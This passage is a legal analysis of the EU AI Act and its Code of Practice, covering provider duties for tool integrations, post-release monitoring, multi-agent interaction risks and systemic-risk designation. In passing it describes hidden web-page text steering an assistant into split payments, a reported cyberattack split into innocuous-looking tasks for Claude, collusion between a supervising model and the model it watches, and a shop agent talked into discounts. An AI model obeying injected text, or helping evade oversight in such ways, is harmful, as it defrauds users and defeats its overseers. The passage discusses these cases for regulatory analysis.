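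Under the Code, the expected context includes integrations that are "planned or considered" for the model. "Considered" is broad, so if the product team is still debating whether an assistant should trade shares, the testers should probably test that use. The context also includes integrations that people currently use with similar models, including other companies' models, but only if the signatory knows of the integration and can't exclude a similar use of its own model.

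The rule on similar models extends the duty beyond the company's own plans. Suppose the company has also been selling its model through an API and knows that developers routinely connect such models to browsers. It should then have tested the model with a browser before the original release, even if its own assistant couldn't use one at the time. If it did, it can rely on those results, because the Code doesn't require signatories to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Only the payment tool and the longer run time would need new tests.

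The company only has to match an equivalent context, so it can build its own imitation of a shopping agent. Nothing in Appendix 3.2 requires it to obtain and test each customer's product. This is much narrower than the duty to evaluate every relevant deployment scenario, which companies lobbied against during the drafting. But the company can't choose an imitation just because it makes the model look safe. The glossary treats a test as a good proxy for behaviour outside the laboratory only if the company can justify it, for instance by recording how the test environment differs from real use.

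The company must also test its safeguards as thoroughly as its reliance on them requires. Suppose it accepts the payment tool because users must confirm each purchase. Its testers then have to find out whether that step still works under attack. Hidden text on a web page might instruct the assistant to split one large payment into many small ones, and a tired user might approve them all. Although the confirmation step is part of the assistant system, the company uses it to justify accepting a risk that stems from the model. If it sells the model to customers who can leave out that step, it needs another justification for them.

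Next the company models how each scenario could unfold and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. User numbers matter most directly at this step. If the assistant has ten million users and the company expects one in a hundred thousand to try to use it for fraud or hacking, there would be 100 would-be attackers. With a hundred million users, there would be 1,000. The Code doesn't require such figures, and a rating such as "moderate" can be enough, but it is hard to see how a company could reach an honest rating without some idea of who will have the tool. The company then judges whether the risk is acceptable, using its capability tiers and everything else it has learned.

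### After release

Measure 3.5 requires monitoring for as long as the model is on the market, and it distinguishes a provider's own products from those of its customers. Signatories that provide or deploy systems containing their own model must monitor the model as part of those systems. The company therefore has to monitor how the model behaves inside the assistant, with the browser and payment tool attached. It could look for unusual purchasing patterns, or long runs that end on websites selling stolen data.

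The commitment is looser for customers' products. Signatories must gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, but they choose suitable methods and need only consider a list of examples. These include user feedback, reporting channels, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and monitoring malware collections and public forums for signs of how people use the model. The Code also requires signatories to make it easier for downstream providers to report serious incidents. None of this obliges signatories to enter a customer's system or read its data.

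Measure 3.5 also requires providers to give independent evaluators free access, normally to the version on the market that is most capable for the risk being evaluated. For cyber offence, that would now be the version with the browser and the five hours, so access to the old chat version would no longer be enough.

Before release, all of this goes into the Model Report, which the company gives to the AI Office. Measure 7.1 requires a description of how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it. Measure 7.3 adds "explanations of uncertainties and assumptions" about use and integration. Here the company might write that it assumes business customers will also require confirmation of payments, and admit that it can't check. It also has to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. (What providers disclose to the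 public can be much thinner.)

Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks no longer holds in some material way, for example because a condition on their own list has come true. If a company wrote that its justification depends on confirmation of payments, and a large customer then drops that step, the company has to reassess the risk. Vague assumptions would spare it some of this work, which gives the AI Office a reason to object to them.

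Measure 7.6 also covers the update in the example almost word for word. Its examples of a material change in affordances include access to new tools and an increase in inference compute. It separately lists a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into systems. Both are given as examples of changes that undermine the justification, so a company could argue that a tool does not undermine the justification if its earlier assessment fully covered that tool. That argument is fair if the earlier tests included the tool, but it would be hard to make for a payment tool that nobody had thought of when the company wrote its first report.

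The deadline for a new assessment depends on who makes the change. When a signatory deliberately changes a model and puts the changed version on the market, it must complete the new assessment and report before release. If a customer connects the model to a payment tool, the signatory has made no deliberate change. It must still act if the integration materially alters the risk, but it has a reasonable time to do so after it becomes aware of the grounds for acting. A tool added by a customer could therefore be on the market for weeks before the signatory assesses it.

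Finally, Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep a detailed description of how systems integrate the model, including how the software components feed into each other. The company must retain this description for at least ten years after the model's release and let the AI Office inspect it on request. It can describe its own assistant in full, including the browser, the payment tool, the confirmation step and the program that stops a run after five hours. For customers' products, it must record such information only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of it.

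This measure has a firmer basis than most because it implements the additional documentation requirements for providers of systemic-risk models in Section 2 of the Act's Annex XI. These include a description of the system architecture where applicable. A company that hasn't signed the Code therefore can't treat integration as entirely someone else's responsibility.

### What a provider can be expected to know

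A few phrases about knowledge limit the duty, and they set different standards. "Known to the Signatory" and "insofar as the Signatory is aware" depend on what the company actually knows. "Reasonably foreseeable" covers what a company could reasonably foresee, even if it never considered it. For example, a company that sells a model to software developers can foresee that some of them will connect it to a browser, so it can't avoid the duty by never discussing that possibility.

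Those softer phrases partly address the developers' complaint that they can't see inside their business customers' products. They also give companies a reason not to ask customers what they are building, because a company that doesn't ask has less to test and document. Other measures limit the benefit of not asking. Signatories must gather information that isn't tied to a particular model, for example by analysing the market and studying past incidents, and monitoring gives them further information. The preamble recognises that cooperating with downstream providers is important and mentions agreements to share information, but it doesn't oblige anyone to sign one. An honest company would learn a fair amount about common integrations and little about unusual ones.

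Under the European Commission's (2025) Guidelines, a company that retrains a model with more than a third of the original compute becomes a provider and takes on the Article 55 duties for its modification. This rule rests partly on the view that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" the resulting change in systemic risk, so it marks the limit of what the original provider has to foresee. A customer who connects a browser to the model uses no training compute and so does not become a provider, however much more dangerous the result may be. The Article 55 duties stay with the original provider. This is one of the better arguments for the broader reading, because if the original provider could ignore tools that others add, no company would have a duty under the rules for models to consider them.

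The example comes out differently depending on who adds the tools to the signatory's model:

| Who adds the browser and payment tool | What the signatory has to do |
|---|---|
| The signatory, in its own assistant | Complete a full assessment before release, then monitor the model inside the assistant |
| A customer, in a common and foreseeable way | Cover that kind of use in the assessment, test an equivalent set-up if it knows of one, and record what it knows |
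| A customer, in a way that nobody could reasonably foresee | Nothing in advance; update the Model Report within a reasonable time after learning of a material change |
| A company that also retrains the model with more than a third of the original compute | Nothing for the modification, because that company becomes the provider of the modified model |

### Companies outside the Code

Everything in the table applies to companies that have signed the Code. Those that haven't, such as Meta, have to prove compliance by other means, and the European Commission expects them to explain why those means are adequate.

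A non-signatory might reply that it never agreed to test expected use contexts or explain its assumptions about integration. That is true, so it doesn't owe the AI Office a Model Report in the Code's format or updates on the Code's timetable. But the argument extends beyond procedure only to the extent that the Code asks for more than Article 55 already requires. The European Commission maintains that the Code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. If that is right, the Act itself already requires the substance of the contextual assessment. However, the Commission also presents the Code as one way of complying, which can include more than the minimum. The Commission can be expected to argue that the Code adds no obligations, but a court could disagree about any particular measure.

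The parts that follow closely from "use", "sources" and Recital 110 are the most likely to survive such a challenge. A non-signatory would have a very weak case if it gave its own model a browser and a payment tool but left both out of its risk assessment, because the recital explicitly mentions access to tools and autonomy. It would also struggle to defend ignoring the ordinary ways in which customers use the model. It would have a better case against testing set-ups that it knows only from competitors' models, because Article 55 doesn't mention them and the company could argue that its own research into likely uses serves the same purpose.

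On the broader reading, a provider must assess integration as a source of the model's systemic risks. It must examine the tools, run time and oversight it chooses for its own products, and the kinds of integration it can reasonably foresee in other companies' products. It need not inspect each customer's system, certify that the system is safe or take over the customer's own duties under the Act. It also need not study every harm a product might do, because the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. The capability reading has the same limit, and the two readings differ very little in practice for a company that adds a payment tool to its own frontier model. They differ most for customers' products, because a provider that follows the Code has to consider how its model might be used in products built on its API, whereas a provider that looked only at the model in isolation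 would not have to.

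## The view that risks between models have no owner

The two readings above disagree about how much of a model's surroundings its provider must examine, but both start from one model and one provider. Some critics of the Act worry instead about harm that arises when AI systems from different companies interact, which can happen even if each system passes every test its maker sets.

In an invented example, five AI agents fish a lake for five owners. The lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles by the start of the next, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the agents take all 40 in the third month. A tester who had put one of these agents on the lake alone would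 have seen it take 12 tonnes a month and the lake refill each time.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) refers to simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a supply of clean water. The models' interactions used up the resource faster, until the system collapsed. A test of one model on its own would have missed this. But a company can run several copies of its own model to play the other users, so the simulations are a reason to test agents in groups, though they don't show that different companies need to test their models together.

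*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, describes a trial closer to real business that Anthropic carried out in 2025. Its model Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money over a month, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Anthropic then used better models and oversight tools, and added another AI agent as "CEO". The shop did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Testing the shopkeeper alone could not have shown whether a second agent would restrain it, but the trial of both agents in Anthropic's offices didn't predict the losses either. Since Anthropic controlled both agents, the episode is better evidence for testing agents in realistic settings than for a gap in responsibility between companies.

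### Markets, crashes and a divided cyberattack

Two of the three people who wrote the article on multi-agent incidents work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems. The article also gives examples from real markets. In Germany, fuel-pricing algorithms began to react to one another, and prices rose although nobody had agreed to raise them. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped out nearly a trillion dollars within minutes.

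These cases show that interactions between systems can cause harm, but they fit the Act's definition of systemic risk badly. The programs involved were far simpler than today's general-purpose models. If simple software can cause a crash, the risk isn't obviously "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. On the reading by degree, critics would have to show that advanced models make such crashes significantly more likely or more severe. The older market cases can't establish this, but it is plausible, because advanced agents can negotiate and change their plans, and their owners may trust them with more money.

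A cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is a better example for the critics. According to Fernández Ashman and colleagues, a state-linked group split its operation into tasks that looked innocuous and gave them to Claude without the context that would have revealed their purpose. Claude carried out all the tasks, so Anthropic could in principle connect them. If the group had spread the tasks across models from three companies, each company would have seen only part of the attack, and perhaps nothing suspicious. Cyber offence is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, so the word "specific" is much less of an obstacle.

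### No provider for the exchange itself

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that an agent is an AI system rather than a model, and systems are the Act's main unit of regulation. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on research by the nonprofit The Future Society, Staes-Polet (2025) describes an agent technically as a general-purpose model with added scaffolding. The Act therefore covers the model and the agent in different chapters, and each has a provider. But when two agents interact, their exchange is neither a model nor a system that anyone has put on the market.

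If a company sells a product in which one agent assigns work to three others, that company is the provider of the whole system, whichever models the agents run on. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, therefore concentrates on interactions between agents from different companies. These agents can interact on a marketplace or through a shared protocol, with nobody in charge of the combination.

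Gardhouse and two colleagues trace the problem to assumptions behind the Act. Legislators assumed that regulators could define an AI system's boundaries at deployment, that its risks would stay fairly stable, and that companies would have clearly separate roles. Autonomous agents strain all three assumptions. The scholars call the result a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is fragmented among many contributors. They don't think disclosure duties will solve it.

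In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026), Gardhouse and Oueslati apply the argument to the Code. They say the Code acknowledges risks that emerge only from interactions between agents, when no single output is harmful, but gives no guidance on how to mitigate them and leaves open whether model providers have any responsibility for them. The Code does lack this guidance, but it gives providers some responsibility for these risks.

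### Where the Code refers to other models

The final *Code of Practice* lists 37 potential sources of systemic risk, four of which concern interaction. Two are propensities: "colluding" with other AI models or systems, and mis-coordination or conflict with them. The other two are listed under affordances and other sources: access to tools, which can include other AI models and systems, and "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems".

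In the Code, "model" normally means a systemic-risk model, but the glossary defines "AI model" to cover every kind. These entries therefore apply whether a signatory's model interacts with a rival's frontier model or with a small free model running on someone's laptop.

According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the drafters presented their third version on 11 March 2025, at the start of the last drafting round. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already contained the four entries in almost the same words. The provisions around them changed more:

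| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The four interaction entries | Potential sources of risk | Potential sources of risk |
| Scenarios of how a risk could come about | Each must include sources of the risk, based at least on the list | Must be "appropriate"; no reference to the list |
| Sharing test methods with other companies | A duty for larger signatories where necessary, partly because models interact | The preamble recognises the advantages of sharing |
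| Safe "ecosystems" of AI agents | An example of a safety mitigation | An example of a safety mitigation |
| Monitoring of agents built on the model | An example of monitoring after release | No specific mention of agents |

The change to the scenarios affects the most serious risks. Under the draft, a signatory describing how its model might enable a cyberattack would have had to base the sources of that risk on the list, which included interactions. The final text does not require this, so a company can write its cyber offence scenarios without considering what its model might do together with others. The rule on safety margins still applies, but it is a much less direct prompt to consider interactions.

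The deleted duty to share methods was the only measure in either version justified by interactions between models. Its premise was that these interactions influence systemic risks, for instance through chain reactions of incidents. Larger signatories would have had to share evaluation tools and good practices, in particular with anyone assessing models that theirs could foreseeably interact with. Even this duty would not have required joint testing, because each company would still have tested its own model.

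The drafters may still have been worried about interaction when they made the deletion. They kept all four entries, and they were shortening the whole text at the time, from 16 commitments on safety and security to 10. The third draft also raised the possibility of an extra set of measures for models used in agentic systems, but the final Code doesn't include one.

Measure 5.1 still lists safe ecosystems of agents as an optional mitigation. The examples in the final text are model identification, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. The draft had a reputation system instead of identification. With identification, an agent could check which model it is dealing with before it accepts an order. Signatories must have appropriate safety mitigations, but they can choose other ones, and they have a commercial reason to. An identification scheme is of little use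 until other companies adopt it, so the first company to build one pays for it and gets little protection.

The Code also lists the ability to trigger chain reactions as a contributing characteristic of systemic risk, whether or not the reactions involve other models. Security measures must guard against "insider threats" from AI models and systems as well as from disgruntled employees. The Model Report must describe how people use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Collusion could matter a great deal in these uses, because a company that relies on one model to supervise another loses that safeguard if the two cooperate.

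### Considering, testing and assessing together

The Code clearly supports a duty to *consider* interaction when a company identifies risks. A company that ignored the interaction entries altogether would breach Measure 2.1. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also counts access to tools and interactions with other models among the considerations in providers' risk management. However, it doesn't cite the entries on collusion and mis-coordination, and it calls the Commission's views on agents "only preliminary". A company can easily satisfy the duty by considering interaction and concluding, with reasons, that it adds nothing to the risk.

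Companies must *test* interaction between models only in some circumstances. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" lets companies leave out a tendency to collude. But testers must also match the model's expected use context, including equivalent tools. If a company plans a product in which its model sends documents to another company's model for translation, the second model is one of those tools, and a proper test must include it or a fair substitute. The same applies to known uses of similar models.

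The testing rules are less clear about an agent that the model only interacts with, such as a seller's agent on a marketplace. A regulator could argue that the sellers are part of the expected use context. However, the Code's examples of that context are scaffolding and tool access, which the company or its customers attach to the model, unlike a seller's agent. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and "emergent properties", and the Code mentions simulations as one possible method. A simulated marketplace would suit this testing well, but a company could choose another method.

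The Code contains no duty to assess the joint behaviour of several companies' models. Its commitments concern risks "stemming from the model", or from a signatory's own models. But the glossary defines a risk source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk "alone or in combination with other factors", so a provider can't dismiss a risk just because it takes two models to cause it. The provider has to assess what its own model contributes, but has no commitment to assess the competitor's contribution and no right to the information it would need to do so.

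A court is unlikely to infer a joint duty on providers from the Act's grammar alone. Critics could rely on the Act instead of the Code, because Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that may stem from "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in the plural. But the article also addresses "providers" in the plural, which could explain the wording, and it doesn't provide for companies to exchange information or divide the work.

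### A hospital, a wholesaler and a manufacturer

Suppose three AI agents trade medicines with one another. A hospital's agent runs on company A's model, a wholesaler's on company B's and a manufacturer's on company C's. In a normal week, the hospital orders 1,000 packs of an antibiotic, the wholesaler passes the order on, and the manufacturer buys ingredients for the same number. The ingredient supplier has enough for up to 350 extra packs. Then an outbreak raises the hospital's need by 100 packs.

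Each model behaves in a way that looks sensible on its own. A's model adds a fifth to any increase as a reserve, and B's adds half. C's passes on increases of up to 150 packs unchanged, but treats anything larger as the start of a shortage and triples it. So the hospital's agent orders 120 extra packs, the wholesaler's orders 180, and the manufacturer's tries to buy ingredients for 540. The supplier can't deliver, news of the shortage spreads, and agents at other hospitals start to stock up.

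Now suppose that each company had tested the whole chain before release, with copies of its own model in all three roles. These are the extra packs that the agents would have ordered at each step:

| Models in the chain | Hospital | Wholesaler | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 120 | 144 | 173 |
| B only | 150 | 225 | 338 |
| C only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A, then B, then C | 120 | 180 | 540 |

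Only the mixed chain exceeds the supplier's limit of 350. All three companies could honestly report that they had tested their agents in groups and found no shortage.

Under the Code, each company would have to consider whether interaction between the models could create a risk to public health. It might reasonably decide that the risk isn't systemic, because ordinary stock-control software and nervous human buyers over-order too. That conclusion would be harder to defend if frontier models had let hospitals across the Union remove the people who used to catch mistaken orders. Company A would have to test its model with simulated trading partners if such partners were part of the model's expected use context. None of the companies would have to test its model with the other two.

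Company C could have found the fault in its own model without help, because the tripling shows up when a tester enters an increase of 200 packs instead of 100. Testing a wide range of inputs can therefore uncover much of what looks like a joint failure. But C can't learn from its own model whether increases above 150 will arrive in practice, since that depends on A's and B's models.

If patients then suffered serious harm, the Code's reporting rules would apply to any signatory whose model had led to it, "directly or indirectly". The company would have 15 days from learning of its model's involvement, or 10 if someone had died, to report the chain of events as far as it knew them. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the Commission's draft guidelines on the Act's separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, because the guidelines assume that a single system causes each incident. The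 Code's wording is better suited to incidents with several causes. But A might know only that its model had ordered 120 extra packs, and C only that 180 had turned into 540. The AI Office would have to piece the chain together from several partial reports, assuming that each company had realised its model was involved.

### Joint testing and the alternatives

A test of all three models together would have revealed the shortage, but a general duty to run such tests would be very expensive. If ten companies each have three models on the market, there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, even without varying the tools or instructions. Testers would have to choose the combinations that matter, and to do that they would need to know which agents actually interact.

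Access is a smaller problem for models than for agents. Company A can usually buy API access to B's model, like any other customer. It can't buy the wholesaler's agent, which has private instructions, spending limits and stock records that B may not have either. The Code's rules on "similarly safe or safer" models reflect a similar limit. They assume that a company knows a competitor's model well enough only if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters.

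Confidentiality also limits what companies can exchange. A measure on sharing in the third draft, later deleted, prohibited signatories from passing on test data that might help criminals or that could leak into training and spoil later tests. It also protected commercially sensitive information. Competition law restricts agreements and exchanges of sensitive information between rivals. Joint safety tests, including tests of whether companies' agents collude, are not necessarily unlawful, but lawyers would want to control what engineers told each other about unreleased models and launch dates.

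The Code also allows a lighter form of cooperation, in which signatories use forecasts produced with other providers to estimate how soon their models will reach a higher level of risk. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the Commission's taskforce of signatories has discussed combining companies' estimates into a view of the whole industry. A combined forecast could help companies anticipate changes in each model's abilities, but it would not show how the models behave towards one another.

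A stronger reply to the critics is that the AI Office could do much of the work of assessing risks between models without making the companies talk to each other. It already receives the signatories' Model Reports and can evaluate models itself. Under Measure 2.1, signatories must also consider relevant information from the Office or the Scientific Panel when they list possible risks. If the Office found that purchasing agents on different models amplified one another's orders, it could tell all the signatories, and each would have to consider the finding. A signatory that had already released its model might also have to update its Model Report, because Measure 7.6 covers developments that suggest an earlier assessment is materially inaccurate.

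On this view, each provider is responsible for its own model's part in a shared harm, and the Office is the natural body to examine the harm as a whole. But the Code can't oblige the Office to do so, and the Office's small safety team would have to do this work alongside its other supervision. The European Commission reports that a recent call for tenders includes a contract for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. It is unclear from the contract's short description whether the contractor will test agents from different companies together.

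## Whether reach or tool access can make a model a systemic-risk model

A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to be a systemic-risk model, however few people use it. A model below that threshold normally becomes one only if the European Commission designates it, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. Some of those criteria concern customers and tools, so a company with a middling model could take on the duties in Article 55 because it sells the model widely or connects it to a lot of software. How far the Commission could go on those grounds depends on a poorly drafted phrase in Article 51 and on difficult questions about how to count users.

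### Seven criteria, three kinds of fact

The Swedish consultancy Springflod reproduces the annex in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). The right-hand column below is an interpretation, because the annex doesn't sort the criteria.

| Point | Criterion | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Model |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set | Model |
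| (c) | Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training | Model |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Model |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Model and set-up |
| (f) | High impact on the internal market due to reach | Deployment |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Deployment |

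The first three points largely measure the same thing. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A model trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations will therefore tend to score low on all three, so any case for designating it has to rest mostly on the other four.

Point (d) is useful to the Commission because it refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", meaning each type of input or output. This suggests that a model could be at the frontier for images or proteins but not for text.

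The Commission must take all of the annex's criteria into account, and Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". The annex does not weight the criteria or set a pass mark.

### Autonomy and tools

Under point (e), the Commission is to look at benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, "including considering" its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. This could mean that tools matter through their effect on test results, so testers give the model a browser or a command line and the Commission looks at the scores. It could also mean that access to tools is relevant in itself, whatever the scores. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page favours the second reading, because it lists autonomy, scalability and tools next to data sets and user numbers and doesn't mention benchmarks there.

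If tool access counts in itself, the Commission has to decide whose tools to count. A provider may offer web search and code execution with its model and include other tools in its own products, and customers can connect almost anything. Counting every tool that a customer could connect would give nearly every model sold through an API the same score. Counting only the provider's own tools would let a provider lower its model's score by leaving them out and publishing instructions for adding them. A workable test would probably count the tools that a provider supplies or supports and those that customers commonly add.

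Autonomy similarly combines a model's abilities, such as working for five hours without losing track of the task, with features of the product, such as permission to do so without human approval. The annex doesn't define "scalability", which could mean how cheaply a company can run many copies of a model at once.

The clearest official support for giving these facts real weight is an answer about AI agents on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help site. Citing point (e), the Commission writes that factors like a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation. The answer is informal, admittedly preliminary and not binding. A factor can also be decisive without being sufficient, as when tools tip a close case that rests partly on good benchmark scores. Moreover, the answer refers to tool *use*, which the Code treats as a capability, whereas the annex refers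 to the tools a model has *access* to, so a lawyer who thinks that only capabilities count could accept the whole answer.

### Ten thousand business users

Under point (f), the Commission must consider whether a model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach. It presumes such an impact once the model is available to 10,000 or more business users that have registered and are "established in the Union". Point (g) adds the number of registered end-users, with no threshold.

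Reaching 10,000 business users settles only one of the seven criteria for classing a model as a systemic risk. The Commission still has to make the overall assessment and decide whether to designate the model. A model with 9,000 business users could also be designated, because the Commission can try to prove high impact in some other way.

Neither the annex nor Recital 111 explains the figure. Its most likely source is the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates "gatekeepers", the large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. That law presumes that a platform service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly active end users in the Union and at least 10,000 yearly active business users established there. The annex uses the same number and the same phrase about establishment, but this is only circumstantial evidence of a link.

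If the AI Act's drafters did borrow the figure of 10,000 business users, they took only part of the gatekeeper test, which also requires a company to be very large and to meet both user thresholds for three years. An app store's business users are sellers who depend on it to reach the public, whereas an AI model's business users are just customers, and plenty of ordinary software suppliers have 10,000 of those.

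The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines, has a user threshold too, but no separate one for businesses:

| Law | Whom it counts | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, point (f) | Registered business users in the Union to whom a model is available | 10,000 | Presumption of high impact due to reach, one criterion among seven |
| AI Act, point (g) | Registered end-users of a model | None | One criterion among seven |
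| Digital Markets Act | Active end users and active business users of a platform service in the Union | 45 million and 10,000 | With tests of size and duration, presumption that the company is a gatekeeper |
| Digital Services Act | Average monthly active recipients of a platform or search engine in the Union | 45 million | Designation, with duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks |

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It had declared 159.1 million users for ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold. The game platform Roblox entered the equivalent class for platforms with only 46.6 million (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces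 EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

User numbers were never the hard part of designating ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) put its search users at 120.4 million in October 2025, when the Commission was still considering whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that search users are only part of ChatGPT's audience, since many conversations don't use the web. They think designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act is no longer far-fetched, but consider it a more demanding test. That law covers search engines, though not generative AI as such.

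ChatGPT's figure of 159.1 million still can't be used for Annex XIII. It counts active users of a service that may run on several OpenAI models, while the annex counts registered users of a model, which may also run inside thousands of other companies' products. The platform law also makes counting easier because it requires search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Chapter V of the AI Act has no such rule for models.

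### How the Commission designates a model

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page describes these alerts as a supplement to the AI Office's own monitoring. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission announced the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026, so any earlier designation would almost certainly have been on the Commission's own initiative.

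Under the Guidelines, the Commission can designate a model in two ways, with different consequences. If the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities and its provider failed to notify the Commission, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine. If the Commission relies on Annex XIII, the duties apply only once it informs the provider. The Commission doesn't expect a company to notify it of a model below 10^25 operations, so the company has done nothing wrong by not notifying.

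Under Article 52, the Commission "may" designate a model based on the Annex XIII criteria, so it can choose not to act even when several criteria point to designation. It also has no deadline for deciding. In the notification procedure, a provider can formally argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but Article 52 does not provide this opportunity for designation under Annex XIII. The provider would presumably still have the general right in EU law to comment before an adverse decision.

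The provider can request reassessment six months after designation, and again six months after any decision to maintain it. If the designation was based on reach, a collapse in customer numbers would be an obvious new reason. Withdrawing a dangerous tool is a harder case, because the Commission refuses to take a model out of the class on the basis of safeguards if its compute put it there. The provider could reply that it has changed one of the facts in point (e) rather than added a safeguard. That seems right on the wording, at least if customers can't put the tool back.

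The Commission can also change the annex by delegated act, a form of secondary law that the Parliament or the Council can block. It can do this by "specifying and updating the criteria", which should allow it to raise the figure of 10,000, or to count active instead of registered users. It can't use this power to rewrite Article 51. But Recital 111 suggests that thresholds for high-impact capabilities could take account of the number of users a model may affect, so reach might one day count in the automatic route.

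Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Guidelines and both sets of FAQs describe the Commission's power to designate models under Annex XIII but give no example of its use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) covers the Scientific Panel, a new scientific adviser and tools for complaints, but names no designated model. These omissions don't prove that there has been no designation, but they are a good reason to check any report of one on a legal website against the Commission's own list.

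### An impact equivalent to what?

Article 51(1)(a) covers a model that has "high impact capabilities". Point (b) covers one that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". But point (a) mentions impact only to describe capabilities, so it is unclear what an impact under point (b) should be equivalent to.

Algolia's *Article 52a*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement, already has the mismatch, so it didn't arise in the final tidying of the text. In that version, the sentence ended with the unclear phrase. The final Act adds "having regard to the criteria set out in Annex XIII", which ties the phrase to a list that includes user numbers.

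On a narrow view, "impact" means the impact that high-impact capabilities would have, so a model without them can't qualify. Recital 111 gives this view some support, since it starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Hacker and colleagues take a similar view, treating such capabilities as necessary, but they warn that a definition based only on compute could miss smaller systems built deeply into critical infrastructure. On a broader view, a model without high-impact capabilities could be designated, but its provider might then find no systemic risk to assess, because a systemic risk must be "specific to" those capabilities.

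On the wider view, a model can qualify without high-impact capabilities. Otherwise, the words "or an impact" in Article 51 would add nothing. Recital 111 also names a significant market impact "due to its reach" as an alternative to such capabilities. Article 51 compares a model's impact with a provision that mentions only capabilities, but the recital compares it with models "captured by the set threshold", meaning those above 10^25 operations, which do have an impact to compare. Under Article 52(5), the Commission reassesses whether a model still presents systemic risks "on the basis of the criteria" in the annex, which suggests that the criteria alone could settle the question.

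The Commission's public statements have shifted in emphasis from reach towards capabilities. In a Q&A from late 2024, the European Commission accepted that a model behind the frontier could be a systemic risk "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding", and it named the number of users, scalability and access to tools as criteria for designation. The spring 2025 version, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, kept the sentence about reach but listed capability evaluations first among the criteria. The Guidelines of July 2025 described systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and mostly repeated the Act on designation. However, the Commission has never dropped impact as an alternative to capabilities. Its General FAQ refers to models whose "capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models", which restates the recital's solution in simpler words.

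The two views are closer than they look if "impact" means the harm a model adds beyond what older models would do anyway. Suppose a frontier model adds 5 units of expected harm per million users and has 10 million users, for a total of 50 units. A model somewhat behind the frontier adds only 1 unit per million users but has 80 million users, for a total of 80. No benchmark would place the second model among the most advanced, yet its impact is at least equivalent to the frontier model's. A third model, no better than those available years ago, adds no further harm however many people use it.

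On this account, reach can make up for a shortfall in capability but can't replace capability entirely. This reading gives the words "or an impact" a function and leaves the designated provider with a real risk to assess. A strict reader could still object that the second model's harm isn't specific to capabilities that "match or exceed" the frontier. The Court of Justice would have to either leave part of Article 51 without effect or stretch Article 3(65). The first would be more awkward, because courts are reluctant to treat words in a statute as surplus.

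### Office software with 40,000 business customers

Suppose a software company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and builds it into its email, word-processing and spreadsheet programs, which 40,000 businesses in the EU use.

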